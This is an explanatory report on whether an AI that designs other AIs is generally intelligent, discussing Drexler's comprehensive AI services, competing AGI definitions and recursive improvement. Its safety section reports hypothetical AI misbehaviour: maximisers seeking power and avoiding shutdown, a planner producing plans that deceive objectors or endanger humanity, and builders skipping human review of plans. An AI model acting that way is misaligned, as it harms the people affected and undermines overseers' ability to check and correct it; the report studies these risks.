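# Would an AI that designs other AIs be generally intelligent?

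## What the question asks

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems design, train or assemble other AI systems. This report calls such a system an AI designer and whatever it makes its product. AI designers range from programs that tune a few settings of a neural network to AI agents that write training code, run experiments and interpret the results. A narrow AI, or specialised AI, does one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or predicting the shapes of proteins. A general intelligence can do, or learn to do, a great many different things. People are the usual example, and a machine with the same sort of breadth is usually called an artificial general intelligence (AGI). AI designers are hard to classify as narrow or general because they do one kind of work, but their products could be good at anything.

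Suppose an AI designer plays the board game Go like a beginner but, given a day and enough computing power, can train a Go program that beats champions. Its own play does not improve in the process. Suppose also that it can do the same for any other task, such as reading X-rays, translating contracts or steering a truck through snow. It would be poor or useless at most of these tasks, but it could build a system that excels at each one. Calling this designer generally intelligent seems generous when it plays Go so badly, but "narrow" seems wrong for something that can have a system ready for any task within a day.

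### How realistic the Go example is

Both halves of the example have close counterparts in practice. The weak player resembles language models from a year or two ago. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, gave several of these models 1,000 Go positions and asked for the next move, accepting any of the candidate moves listed by KataGo, a strong open-source Go program. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found an acceptable move 34.3% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 17.6%, while a version of KataGo that imitates the lowest rank of human beginner managed 67.4%. These scores come from models that are now old, but DeepSeek-R1 got 97.6% on a well-known set of mathematics problems in the same study, so a system can be strong at technical work and still play Go worse than a novice.

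The one-day champion is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). It started from random play and knew only the rules. Its neural network takes a board position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. A search procedure uses those numbers to explore possible continuations and produce better move probabilities. The program plays itself, choosing moves by search, and training adjusts the network to match the search's probabilities and the actual results of the games more closely. The improved network plays the next games. After eight hours of training in Go, AlphaZero surpassed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. It used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games and another 64 to train the network.

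AlphaZero also shows how the word "general" can mislead. Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm, with almost the same settings, for chess, shogi and Go, but they trained a separate copy for each game. The "general" in their title describes the training method. Each trained copy is narrow and can play only its own game.

People at DeepMind wrote AlphaZero's training method, so AlphaZero is not an AI designer. A closer and more recent case is *AutoGo*, Eric Jang's public code repository, in which Anthropic's Claude runs the experiments for building a Go program while a person comments on the results. Jang's best program wins 77% of its games against a recent release of KataGo, though Jang does not state how long each side had to think. In a May 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Jang said that work that once took a DeepMind research team and millions of dollars now takes a few thousand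 dollars of rented computing. So "a day and enough computing power" is a realistic condition, at least for Go. The example is still hypothetical because its AI works without someone like Jang and on any task, not just Go.

### Good's inference and its converse

The idea that machines might take over the design of machines goes back to the early decades of AI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow that would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines.

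If a machine is defined as exceeding people at every intellectual activity, it must also exceed them at designing machines. The question here is the converse, whether an AI that can design other AIs must also be generally intelligent. That doesn't follow from logic alone, just as skill at training athletes doesn't make a coach fast.

Getting from design ability to general ability requires a further premise, and there are two candidates. The first is a claim about what "can do" means, that a system can do whatever it can build on demand an AI to do. On this premise, a system that can design an AI for any task already has every ability, if only indirectly through the AIs it builds. The second is that nothing could design good AIs for any task without understanding a great deal about those tasks. The designer would then have broad intelligence itself, however well or badly it played Go. No experiment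 would settle the first premise, since it concerns the meaning of words, but evidence does bear on the second, which might be false. Treating the two as one premise causes much confusion, since a person can accept either and reject the other.

The philosopher David Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010) defends Good's line of thought overall but gives reasons for caution here. Good's explosion requires a first machine that designs better than people do, and it also requires each gain in intelligence to bring a proportionate gain in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers allows that this second condition could fail, because a more intelligent system need not be a better designer. If intelligence and design ability can diverge in highly intelligent systems, they can also diverge in less intelligent ones. Chalmers notes that the chain of improvement could in principle start from a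 system far below human level overall, so long as it could improve itself or design better successors. Such a system closely resembles the AI designer in the Go example.

Chalmers also has a notation that separates having an ability from being able to create a system that has it. Let G(x) measure how much of some capacity a system x has. Then G′(x) is the highest value of G among all the systems that x is able to create. If G measures strength at Go, the Go designer's G(x) is a beginner's and its G′(x) is a champion's. The definitions don't require the two values to be related. Chalmers does expect design skill to correlate more closely with G′ than with G. For example, a better designer is not especially likely to be happier, but is somewhat more likely to be able to create happy systems. Few people would call a designer happy because it can create happy systems. It is less clear whether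 they should call the Go designer good at Go, because it can at least use the system it builds to supply the moves.

Chalmers found it "not obvious" that there would be systems less intelligent than people with the power to amplify intelligence, and thought humans were the clearest case of a system that has that power. His paper mentions two other candidates: the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself, which nobody had built, and evolution. Evolution produced human intelligence without any intelligence or foresight, which counts against the view that only a general intelligence can make one. But it took an enormous amount of time and can't produce designs on request, and Chalmers sets it aside by reserving the word "creation" for something more direct. An AI that designs other AIs on request within a day has to know which designs are worth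 trying, and how much it has to know is the factual half of the dispute.

### Three grades of AI designer

"Designs AI" covers work of very different difficulty, and an argument that holds for one grade of AI designer may fail for another.

A search-bound designer looks for the best option in a search space, a set of possible designs that people have defined beforehand. In the interview, Jang describes the older practice, in which researchers listed settings such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the network) and the number of layers, and a program tried combinations until it found good ones. DeepMind tuned the search settings of AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, in roughly this way. Such a program can choose better settings than its makers would, but it can't produce a design outside the space, so a search over the layers of a Go network will never produce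 a translator.

An on-request designer receives a task and returns a specialised AI that does it. The Go designer is an example. It has to find or generate the data, choose a network and a training method, notice when training has gone wrong, and decide whether the result is good enough. Current coding agents do much of this. Jang, working mostly with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, found that an agent could notice a weak training signal in one layer of a network and change that layer, or invent a new way of varying the training data and rewrite the code to use it. The agents were much worse at choosing the next experiment and abandoning unproductive lines of work, and Jang often had to ask the right question before they would find a bug. Jang also said that stronger models might not have these weaknesses, so they are weak evidence of what an on-request designer must be like.

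A full R&D designer runs all of AI research and development. It decides for itself what is worth building, devises new methods, and works on its own successor as well as on other systems. This makes it part of recursive improvement, in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which then help make better ones still. Good's ultraintelligent machine would be at least a full R&D designer.

The question as posed is about the on-request designer, but the words "any task" make it harder to separate from a full R&D designer, because designing AI designers is itself a task. An on-request designer that could meet every request could build a better version of itself when someone asked, and a customer who kept asking would get most of what a full R&D designer could do. The customer would still have to choose what to ask for, and people will disagree about whether that choice is a detail or the larger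 part of intelligence.

### Two axes on which definitions differ

Even if people agreed on the facts about an AI that designs other AIs, whether it counted as generally intelligent would depend on the definition of general intelligence, and there are many. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) sort the well-known definitions along two axes. The first is whether a system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them. The second is which tasks count, for which they list four options: anything, anything important, anything humans can do, and anything important that humans can do.

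The definitions in this report come from several sources. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter are theorists of machine intelligence, and Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind. François Chollet is an AI researcher known for tests of reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles. Dan Hendrycks led a large group that based its definition on a profile of ten human abilities. OpenAI put its definition in its charter. Nils Nilsson, an early AI researcher, wrote about human-level AI in 2005, before the term "AGI" was common.

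| Which tasks count | The system must do them | The system must be able to learn them |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | Legg and Hutter: achieving goals "in a wide range of environments", in principle all computable ones | Hassabis: learning anything computable, given enough time, memory and data |
| Anything important | No well-known definition | Goldfeder and colleagues: adapting to exceed people at any human task, and to useful tasks beyond human reach |
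| Anything humans can do | Hendrycks and colleagues: matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | Chollet: efficiency in acquiring new skills |
| Anything humans can do that is important | OpenAI: outperforming people at "most economically valuable work" | Nilsson: systems that people can teach to do paid jobs |

Some of these placements are rough. Chollet's definition is in the human row because its stated aim is "human-like general intelligence", though its wording would allow any scope of tasks. Hassabis has also described AGI as a system able to do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do, which belongs in a different row and column. One person can hold two definitions without noticing, and an AI that designs other AIs is the kind of system that would meet one but not the other.

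Judged alone, the AI designer in the example fails the definitions in the "do" column, almost regardless of scope. It plays Go badly and does most other things badly too.

The "learn" column is harder, because those definitions suit systems that change themselves. Ma and colleagues give a clear example of this kind of change. They took a general language model that scored 1.4% on their Go test, trained it on positions annotated by KataGo and on worked reasoning in mathematics and code, and then rewarded it for good moves. The same network then scored 88.1% and had also improved at mathematics. (People arranged the training, so this shows a capacity to learn and is not a case of an AI designer.) The Go designer, by contrast, puts the new skill in a separate program, and its own network may not have changed at all. One could say that the designer has learned a skill and stores it elsewhere,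 much as people store phone numbers in a phone, or that it has only acquired a tool. The definitions in the "learn" column don't settle which is right, though at least one supplies a measure. Goldfeder and colleagues use speed of adaptation, and the Go designer takes a day.

Scope matters again for real AI designers. The imagined designer can handle any task by stipulation, so it meets whatever scope a definition sets, though Goldfeder and colleagues deny that handling any task is possible. AlphaZero's training method suits games with exact rules and a definite result. A designer that could produce champions only at such games would meet none of the four scopes, however many games it covered.

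In this field, one system commonly receives different verdicts under different definitions. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check one claim against five families of definition. The claim was that current generative AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It held only under the family that measures performance. It did not hold under three others, and it could not be judged under the economic family without data on how far AI had replaced workers. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, and another scorer might change a verdict or two. That would not affect the main point, which is that skill at tasks and efficiency at learning new ones are different quantities, and more data about one does not make it a measure of the other.

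### Four views

There are four views on whether the AI designer is generally intelligent. The first is that it is, because general intelligence is the ability to build new AIs on demand, so its poor play at Go doesn't matter. This view is close to Eric Drexler's picture of advanced AI as a set of services that can develop further services. The second is that the designer is a specialist with one remarkable skill and lacks most of the abilities that a definition like that of Hendrycks and colleagues would require. The third is that the designer and its products are generally intelligent together, as a composite system, but no single member is. The fourth is that the question has no single answer, because "generally intelligent" is too loose a label to be true or false of the designer until someone specifies which tasks count and how quickly it must master them. Goldfeder and colleagues' case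 against the whole idea of generality supports this view.

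## The view that building new AIs on demand is general intelligence

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes the fullest case for the view that something like the Go designer is generally intelligent. Eric Drexler, an engineer whose earlier work was on nanotechnology, wrote the technical report at the University of Oxford. Much of the literature on advanced AI at the time imagined a single machine with plans of its own, but Drexler started from the way companies were already producing AI, through research and development that created separate systems for tasks such as translating text, recognising speech and searching the web. Each system provides a service, which is a task it performs for a client, either a person or another program. Drexler expected this pattern to lead to Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a growing collection of services that covers more and more tasks. His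 argument depends on one service in that collection, which is developing new services.

### The argument step by step

Drexler spreads the argument over several short sections of the report. In order, it runs as follows:

1. General intelligence requires an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and so to perform new tasks.
2. When people build AI as a tool, each capability corresponds to a service that the AI could provide.
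3. To develop a capability is to implement a system that provides it. The system that does the implementing need not change.
4. Developing AI services is itself a set of tasks, and AI systems can come to perform all of them.
5. An AI service that can develop any new service therefore has the open-ended ability in premise 1, and is general artificial intelligence.

Premise 3 is the unusual one. Drexler thinks the boundary between changing oneself and changing something else means much less for software than for people. People tend to treat learning to program and programming a machine as different kinds of achievement, because the first changes the person's brain and the second changes something outside it. But if a program writes and installs a better version of one of its parts, an engineer can describe that as self-modification or as one program updating another, and the computer does the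 same thing either way. On this view, it hardly matters whether the Go designer's new skill ends up in its own network or in a separate program.

Drexler also has a practical reason. A fleet of self-driving cars can gather millions of miles of experience a day. A central process can train an upgraded driving system on all of it, test the result and send it back to every car. Each car then benefits from far more driving than it could do alone, without modifying itself. This is a good reason to expect AI systems to improve without changing themselves, but a weaker reason to say that whatever builds a skill also has it, since nobody would conclude that the central process can drive.

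Drexler deduces premise 4 from the assumption that advances in AI will gradually automate all human tasks. The parts of AI R&D that people still do are human tasks, so advances in AI will gradually automate those as well. The deduction is valid, but it assumes that AI as a whole will be able to do everything people do, which is most of what a sceptic about general AI would deny. The argument's contribution is that automated development could arrive before most of the services it will go on to supply. AI R&D breaks down into fairly narrow technical jobs, such as designing chips or searching for network architectures, and none of them requires competence at everything.

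In 2019, automated methods could search only among designs that people had laid out, and Drexler expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time. The coding agents in Jang's Go project have since gone a little past that limit, with Jang's guidance.

Premise 1 says what general intelligence requires, but meeting a requirement isn't always enough, so there is a gap between the premise and the conclusion. Drexler closes it by treating general intelligence and general capability development as equivalent. Late in the report, he says that a general intelligence must be able to "learn and apply" knowledge and skills with no fixed limit on their range, including designing machines, doing science and planning years ahead. He says that CAIS must be able to "develop and apply" the same range of abilities, and that the two concepts are the same. The only difference is that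 "develop" has replaced "learn", which premise 3 permits. A reader who accepts premise 3 has little reason to reject the conclusion, unless general intelligence also requires something that a collection of services would lack, such as goals of its own.

"Any new service" is also a weaker claim than it seems. The report calls the future range of services "asymptotically comprehensive". Asked what that meant during a 2018 talk also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler admitted to probably abusing the word "asymptotic" and said that both the range of tasks and the skill at each would keep increasing. So CAIS moves toward the Go designer's ability to handle any task, with no date by which it gets there. The report also says that even a perfectly general learning method would not make a system competent at everything, because time, information and computing power are limited.

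### Services as tiles over a space of tasks

A collection of narrow systems would not look general to a client who had to know which of ten thousand programs to call. Drexler answers this by picturing every possible task as a point in a space, with similar tasks close together. An AI service covers a region of the space, like a tile on a floor. A system that only identifies faces is a small tile, and one that translates between a hundred languages is a much larger one. Gaps between tiles are tasks for which no service exists yet. The space needs many dimensions because tasks differ in many ways. For example, a request to label the objects in a picture might concern a street, a desert or the surface of Mars, and the client might want an instant rough answer or a slow, very reliable one.

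A collection of AIs can handle a broad range of tasks even if each AI handles only a few, so on this view the weakness of individual systems, including the Go designer's weakness at Go, doesn't count against generality.

The picture becomes a mechanism once tasks and services have coordinates. Neural networks already represent images, sentences and products as vectors, which are lists of tens to thousands of numbers, and training arranges the vectors so that similar things get similar lists. A common way to compare two vectors q and k is their cosine similarity:

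cos(q, k) = (q · k) / (|q| |k|)

The top line multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line divides out their lengths. Two vectors that point the same way score 1. Two random vectors with a thousand numbers each typically score within a few hundredths of 0, so a score well above 0 is very unlikely to be an accident.

To match requests with services, developers would train one network to turn requests into vectors and another to turn services into vectors in the same space, so that each request is near the services that handle it well. Suppose each vector had just three numbers, for language, images and medicine. A translation service might be at (1, 0, 0), a service that labels street scenes at (0, 1, 0), and one that reads X-rays at (0, 0.8, 0.6). A request to read a CT scan might be at (0, 0.6, 0.8). Its similarity to the three services is 0, 0.6 and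 0.96, so the X-ray reader would either handle the request or serve as the starting point for building a better service.

Drexler points out that this kind of lookup already works at large scale. A method from 2017 could find the hundred nearest neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds on one processor, and the retailer Alibaba used it to recommend products across billions of items and customers. The search is therefore fast enough, but producing good vectors could be difficult. Alibaba can learn from a vast record of what shoppers searched for and bought, and there is no comparable record of how well each AI system did on each kind of task. Two requests can also be very similar but differ in the one respect that matters, such as whether a chest X-ray is of an adult or a newborn. Drexler says the spatial picture would still hold if another way of matching proved better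 than vectors. A language model can do the same job by reading descriptions of the available tools and picking one.

Drexler imagines further layers of tiles beneath the main one, made up of AIs that design other AIs, to catch requests that fall through the gaps. The next layer down consists of metalearning systems, which have learned how to learn a certain kind of task and can train a new network for it when a request arrives. They cover wide areas but respond slowly, and the first client pays for the data and computing. The layer below that consists of systems for AI R&D, which are broader, slower and more expensive still, and might search through architectures, training methods and data sets before they find something that works.

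The Go designer would be one very large tile in the bottom layer, with a delay of a day. Only the first request for each task is delayed. Once the designer has built a Go player, that program becomes an ordinary tile in the top layer, and the next client gets an answer at once.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose that a natural history museum has 400,000 pinned beetles, each with a handwritten label, and wants the labels in a database. The museum types its request in ordinary language. One AI service turns the request into a task description and asks about whatever is unclear, such as which languages the labels are in and whether a wrong date is worse than a blank one. Another service converts the description into a vector and searches for existing systems with similar vectors. It finds one that reads old letters and one that extracts names and dates from typed forms, but neither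 is suitable. Both do badly on a few sample labels because the collectors abbreviated place names and wrote in letters a millimetre high.

The request now passes to the development services. The letter reader is a near match, so a metalearning service starts from a copy of it and requests transcriptions of two thousand labels from the museum. If the error rate is still too high after training on these, the request passes down another layer, to R&D services that try different network designs or generate artificial labels in period handwriting to enlarge the training set. Separate services then test the new system. Drexler wants some of them to be adversarial, searching for labels on which the system fails, and wants the testing done before anyone relies on it.

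The museum receives a label reader that doesn't change while in use. It can't develop AI, because reading labels doesn't require that. When curators correct its mistakes, the corrections go back to the development services, which may release an improved version a month later. The label reader also joins the catalogue of services, so a herbarium with a similar problem may not need any new development.

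In this story, only the product learned to read beetle labels. The services that interpreted, matched, trained and tested each did only part of the design work. This is one way CAIS differs from the Go designer as described so far. Drexler says that the general capacity to develop services is "not itself a thing or an agent" but a pool of functions that many coordinated services supply. Someone who holds the view in this section can still treat the development services together as a single AI designer and say that it is generally intelligent. Drexler's argument supports that step, though Drexler would probably see little point in grouping the services this way.

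### What large language models changed

Drexler's report came out a month before OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2. In 2023, with GPT-4 available, Drexler compared the report with what had happened since. The main surprise was that a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions, whereas Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Drexler kept the central claim and restated it in terms of behaviour, saying that a set of AI systems that can develop and coordinate services of every kind amounts to general intelligence. Drexler also noted that developers still specialise their general models through further training or instructions, so general ability makes specialised roles easier to fill.

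Other parts of the report needed more revision. It had argued that a single general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services. Drexler now thought that language models had weakened this argument considerably, though not fatally, and that general agents might be easier to develop than the report supposed. Drexler also thought the flat floor of tiles described current practice less accurately than a more stable arrangement in which certain systems regularly delegate certain kinds of work to others.

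*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023) makes a similar criticism from outside. It accepts much of the report but says the report neglected foundation models, large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many purposes. Readers could get the impression that developers would train a new model for every task in the economy. A commenter on the essay went further and thought that AI was heading toward one huge system that acts as a unit, and that GPT-4 was a substantial step in that direction.

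These are serious criticisms of the forecast. They affect the five-step argument less, since none of its steps is about how many systems there will be, but they do make it less important. If one model can already do most tasks, it arguably counts as general under the definitions in the "do" column without building anything. Its ability to build other AIs matters only for tasks it can't do itself, or can't do well or cheaply enough. The Go designer, which can do almost nothing directly, is then a less typical case than it would have seemed in 2019.

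Drexler's more recent essays give language models the central role but keep the specialists. *Orchestrating Intelligence* (June 2025) argues that generality becomes a specialised role, in which a large model interprets the request, tracks the context and directs smaller models with more knowledge of their own fields. Part of the argument is economic. The computing needed to train a model grows with its number of parameters (its adjustable internal values) multiplied by the amount of training text. The best amount of text also grows with the number of parameters, so the computing needed rises with the square of the model's size. The computing used to train one model with 500 billion parameters could instead train 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 with 5 billion, and together the smaller models could hold ten to a hundred times as much information. The calculation leaves out the cost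 of finding good data and expert judges for 10,000 specialities. Drexler accepts that these costs, along with the difficulty of coordination, had kept results modest, and expects AI assistance to reduce them.

Drexler writes in the same essay that a model that specialises in orchestration "could direct enormous AI resources while in itself having minimal capabilities", which fits the Go designer almost exactly. But elsewhere in the essay he describes orchestrators as specialising in comprehension and high-level reasoning, and he adds in a footnote that they need wisdom about what to ask for. Those aren't minimal capabilities in any ordinary sense. The essay is more convincing if "minimal" means little specialist knowledge, but then it gives less support to the idea of a designer that is hopeless at nearly everything except design.

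*The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, another essay in Drexler's series, shows a similar shift. It repeats the earlier conclusion that when automated R&D can supply focused tools on demand, it seems natural to call the result artificial, general and intelligent. The reason is also the same: coordinating tools is just another task, and "nothing hinges on the generality of any tool". In the next paragraph, however, Drexler credits language models with a more integrated kind of generality, which they use to understand tasks, propose solutions and judge results. Generality came from the whole system in the 2019 report, but in the later essays some of it also lies within the language model, which does much of the designing.

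In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which looks back on two years of these essays, Drexler describes intelligence as a resource, not an entity. Taken literally, this makes the question about the Go designer slightly misphrased, like asking whether a power station is electricity. The useful questions would be how much general capability is available, to whom, and how quickly it can meet a new demand.

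### Whether a general intelligence must be an agent

Many people who write about AGI instead mean a single system that pursues goals. Drexler said in the 2018 talk that the model needed its own name for this reason. "Comprehensive" in CAIS plays the same role as "general" in AGI, but the new name doesn't suggest an agent. The model does include agents, as products. Drexler is happy to call a self-driving car an agent because it plans and acts toward a goal, but that goal is only to complete a trip.

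Drexler's favourite example of high intelligence without agency is translation. Translating chemistry textbooks well requires knowing chemistry, and translating novels well requires knowing a great deal about human motives. A system could have all this knowledge and still only take in one string of characters and return another. The example shows that broad knowledge can exist without open-ended goals, but not that a system could do every task without them, since running a company for ten years looks much less like translation.

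Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI risk, defended the agent conception in an online discussion soon after the report appeared. Dai took AGI to mean something that approximates a maximiser of expected utility. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number that expresses how much an agent prefers it. The expected utility of an action is the average of these numbers, with each outcome weighted by its probability if the agent takes that action:

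EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is the action, o runs over the possible outcomes, P is probability and U is utility. A maximiser chooses the action with the highest total. A Go program that values a win at 1 and a loss at 0 picks the move with the best chance of winning, and its utility doesn't depend on anything after the game. An agent whose utility depends on the whole future of the world is very different, even though it follows the same formula.

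Dai thought this made AGI a fairly compact category, whereas "service" covered everything from simple image classifiers to strategic planners and AI researchers. The most capable services were hard to separate from AGI, so Dai thought the word might be useful for the AI of 2019 but useless for much more powerful systems. The complaint is fair, because calling both the museum's label reader and a system that runs a national research programme "services" tells us very little about either.

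Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who mainly doubted whether separate services could combine well enough, replied that AGIs might be maximisers but that this shouldn't be part of the definition. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, questioned whether Dai's category was compact. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, because one can always assign a high number to whatever the system does. One could attribute preferences to a pocket calculator in this way and learn nothing. Dai agreed that the first statement had been too simple, and suggested that an AGI tries to steer the future according to some order of preference, using a wide range of competences.

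Shah answered by separating two properties that people might call AGI. If AGI means something that can do every task people can do, a truly comprehensive collection of services is AGI. But that collection need not work by searching through long-term plans for one that achieves an unlimited goal, including plans that deceive or overpower anyone in the way. Shah accepted either meaning, so long as people said which one they were using.

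This seems right, and it removes much of the disagreement. A group can also fail to be a maximiser even when every member is one. Suppose three AI services vote on options A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each service has consistent preferences, but no utility function can represent the majority's, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C and C higher than A. So even a collection of agents need not be an agent in Dai's sense, though it could still become one if someone arranged it to serve a single goal.

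### What turns on this for safety

People worry about maximisers because almost any goal without limits is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference, which gives an agent reason to acquire power and avoid being switched off. If general intelligence had to take this form, nobody could have the benefits of general AI without the danger. Drexler accepts that this reasoning is often correct for systems that persistently pursue unbounded goals, but argues that high capability doesn't depend on such goals. A system that has to finish an assignment on time and within budget has no use for unlimited resources.

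Training gives some support to this. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), Drexler observes that developers optimise models to predict text, answer questions and follow instructions, not to survive. Evolution selected organisms for survival, so expectations based on animals may mislead. Still, a trained system can acquire tendencies that nobody put in its objective. Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that language models can take on the role of a power-seeking agent when prompted, and the later essays list deceptive behaviour among the remaining risks.

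Dai and Shah tested the point on a simple case. Shah imagined a plan maker, which thinks for an hour and returns a plan, and a plan executor, which carries out the next step. Each has a bounded task, but together they could handle a very wide range of problems. Shah at first said that the pair would have no drive toward power. Dai asked what would happen if someone requested a plan to cure cancer. In an hour, the plan maker might produce a plan that involved deceiving people who would object, or even human extinction, and the executor would carry it out. The dangerous subgoals would then be in the plan rather than in the system, and Shah conceded that the original statement was wrong.

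That move has some value, because people can read a plan before anyone acts on it, and they can't easily read the goals of a neural network. But it protects people only if someone reads the plan. Splitting general intelligence into services makes oversight easier to add, but doesn't stop a builder from leaving it out. Dai had in mind a builder in a hurry who skips the reading and feeds the plans straight to the executor.

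The order in which services arrive matters too. Drexler thought highly capable services could come before dangerous agents, leaving time to use those services to build defences. Dai doubted the gap would be long, because anyone with access to the services could connect them into an agent or ask them to design one. Dai also suspected that many risky services need only narrow technical skill, while services that help people avoid mistakes need broad judgment and so might come later. Shah agreed that the length of the gap was important and that Drexler's arguments weren't strong enough to convince everyone. In 2023, Drexler thought general agents were likely to be developed, which makes a long gap harder to count on.

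The Go designer can stop after every request, have no goals of its own and still be generally intelligent by Drexler's argument. But a designer that can build an AI for any task can also build an agent with unlimited goals, and it will do so for any client who asks unless something in the designer or around it prevents this.

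## The view that an AI that designs AIs is a specialist

People who regard the Go designer as a specialist think it is extraordinarily good at one kind of work, designing AIs. The results of that work are useful everywhere, but in their view this is little evidence of the designer's other abilities. They see it much like a good recruiter, who can find a radiologist within a day but can't read X-rays. The comparison is imperfect, because a recruiter finds skills that already exist and the Go designer has to create them. But creating things is specialised work too, and someone can make violins without playing them well.

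This view depends on a definition of general intelligence that includes AI design as only one part, or leaves it out. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed such definition.

### Ten abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues define an AGI as an AI that matches the range and quality of a well-educated adult's thinking. To make this measurable, they use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities. Psychologists developed it over about a century by giving people many different tests and finding which scores tend to rise and fall together. The definition has ten parts based on the broad abilities in this theory. Each is worth 10%, and an AI that scores 100% counts as an AGI.

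| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
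| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a user discussed yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two made-up words rhyme | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Read, write, calculate and react quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

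Both models and their total scores are now out of date, but the unevenness of the scores still matters. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new memories. In a person, that combination would suggest a brain injury. Human abilities tend to go together, so we can reasonably guess that someone who designs good AI systems can also follow a film and remember yesterday's conversation. That guess is much less safe for a machine, because training can push one ability far ahead of the others.

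Hendrycks and colleagues test what well-educated people can commonly do and deliberately leave out specialised know-how, however valuable, so their tests include neither Go nor AI design. The Go designer therefore isn't marked down for playing Go like a beginner, and it gets no direct credit for its one great talent, AI design. A generous estimate would give it full marks for reading and writing, mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning, because it has to understand requests and work out designs, and 5% in total for the other seven abilities. Its score would then be 35%, between GPT-4's and GPT-5's.

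Leaving AI design off the list may seem arbitrary, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other tasks and other weights could be reasonable. So let AI design be an eleventh ability with a share w of the total, and give the Go designer full marks for it:

score = 100w + 35(1 − w)

The designer scores 41.5% if AI design counts for a tenth of the total and 67.5% if it counts for half. It reaches 100% only when w is 1, meaning that AI design is all of general intelligence. That is close to Drexler's position, so changing the weights can't produce a compromise between the two views. The designer will score below 100% on any list that gives weight to an ability it lacks.

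A single total can also make an uneven system look better than it is. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, and point out that an AI with a score of 90% but no memory storage would still be badly impaired. The Go designer looks worse if we report all ten scores, as they recommend, or if we use a later proposal's formula, in which strength in one ability can't fully make up for the lack of another.

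### Recursive AI as a separate category

Near the end of the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues define seven kinds of AI that they consider strategically important, including AGI and Recursive AI. A Recursive AI can "independently conduct the entire AI R&D lifecycle" and so create markedly more advanced AI systems without human input. That makes it a full R&D designer, a grade above the Go designer, which works only on request. The paper says that some of the seven kinds can arrive before or after AGI.

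It doesn't discuss the order for Recursive AI in particular, but the definitions allow either to come first. AGI could come first, because most well-educated adults couldn't run an AI laboratory, and an AI that only matched them might not be able to either. Recursive AI could come first if it fell short of an educated adult in some other way, even a trivial one. An AI that did all of AI R&D but couldn't keep a beat would score 99% instead of 100%, and few people would think it much less intelligent as a result.

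The specialist view is more interesting if a Recursive AI could lack many of the ten abilities, but some of the paper's remarks suggest that this is less likely. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that the abilities depend on one another, and they argue that the usual ways of coping without long-term memory fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. AI research has many such tasks. So the paper gives good reason to treat Recursive AI and AGI as different concepts, but little reason to expect a Recursive AI with only two or three of the abilities.

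Hendrycks and colleagues also think Recursive AI could lead to superintelligence, which they define as an AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains. On their definitions, then, a specialist that falls short of AGI could still be dangerous, because it could start the process that leads to superintelligence.

### Workarounds and the illusion of generality

The paper calls using a strength to cover a weakness a "capability contortion". Its two main examples concern memory. Developers often make up for a language model's lack of lasting memory with a very large context window, which is the amount of material the model can take into account at once. An assistant that can't remember a month's work on a program can then reread all the code each time. This is expensive, and the model may cope badly with so much material.

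The other example is external search, in which a program looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model before it answers. This reduces invented facts, but Hendrycks and colleagues think it hides two faults. The model can't reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no growing memory of its own experience. They say such workarounds can create a "brittle illusion of general capability".

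The criticism that an AI is using a strength to cover a weakness was not originally about AI designers that rely on their products, but it is easy to extend to them. When a user asks for a Go move, an AI that has designed a Go program can pass the position to the program and return its answer. The user sees a champion's move, although the AI itself still plays like a beginner.

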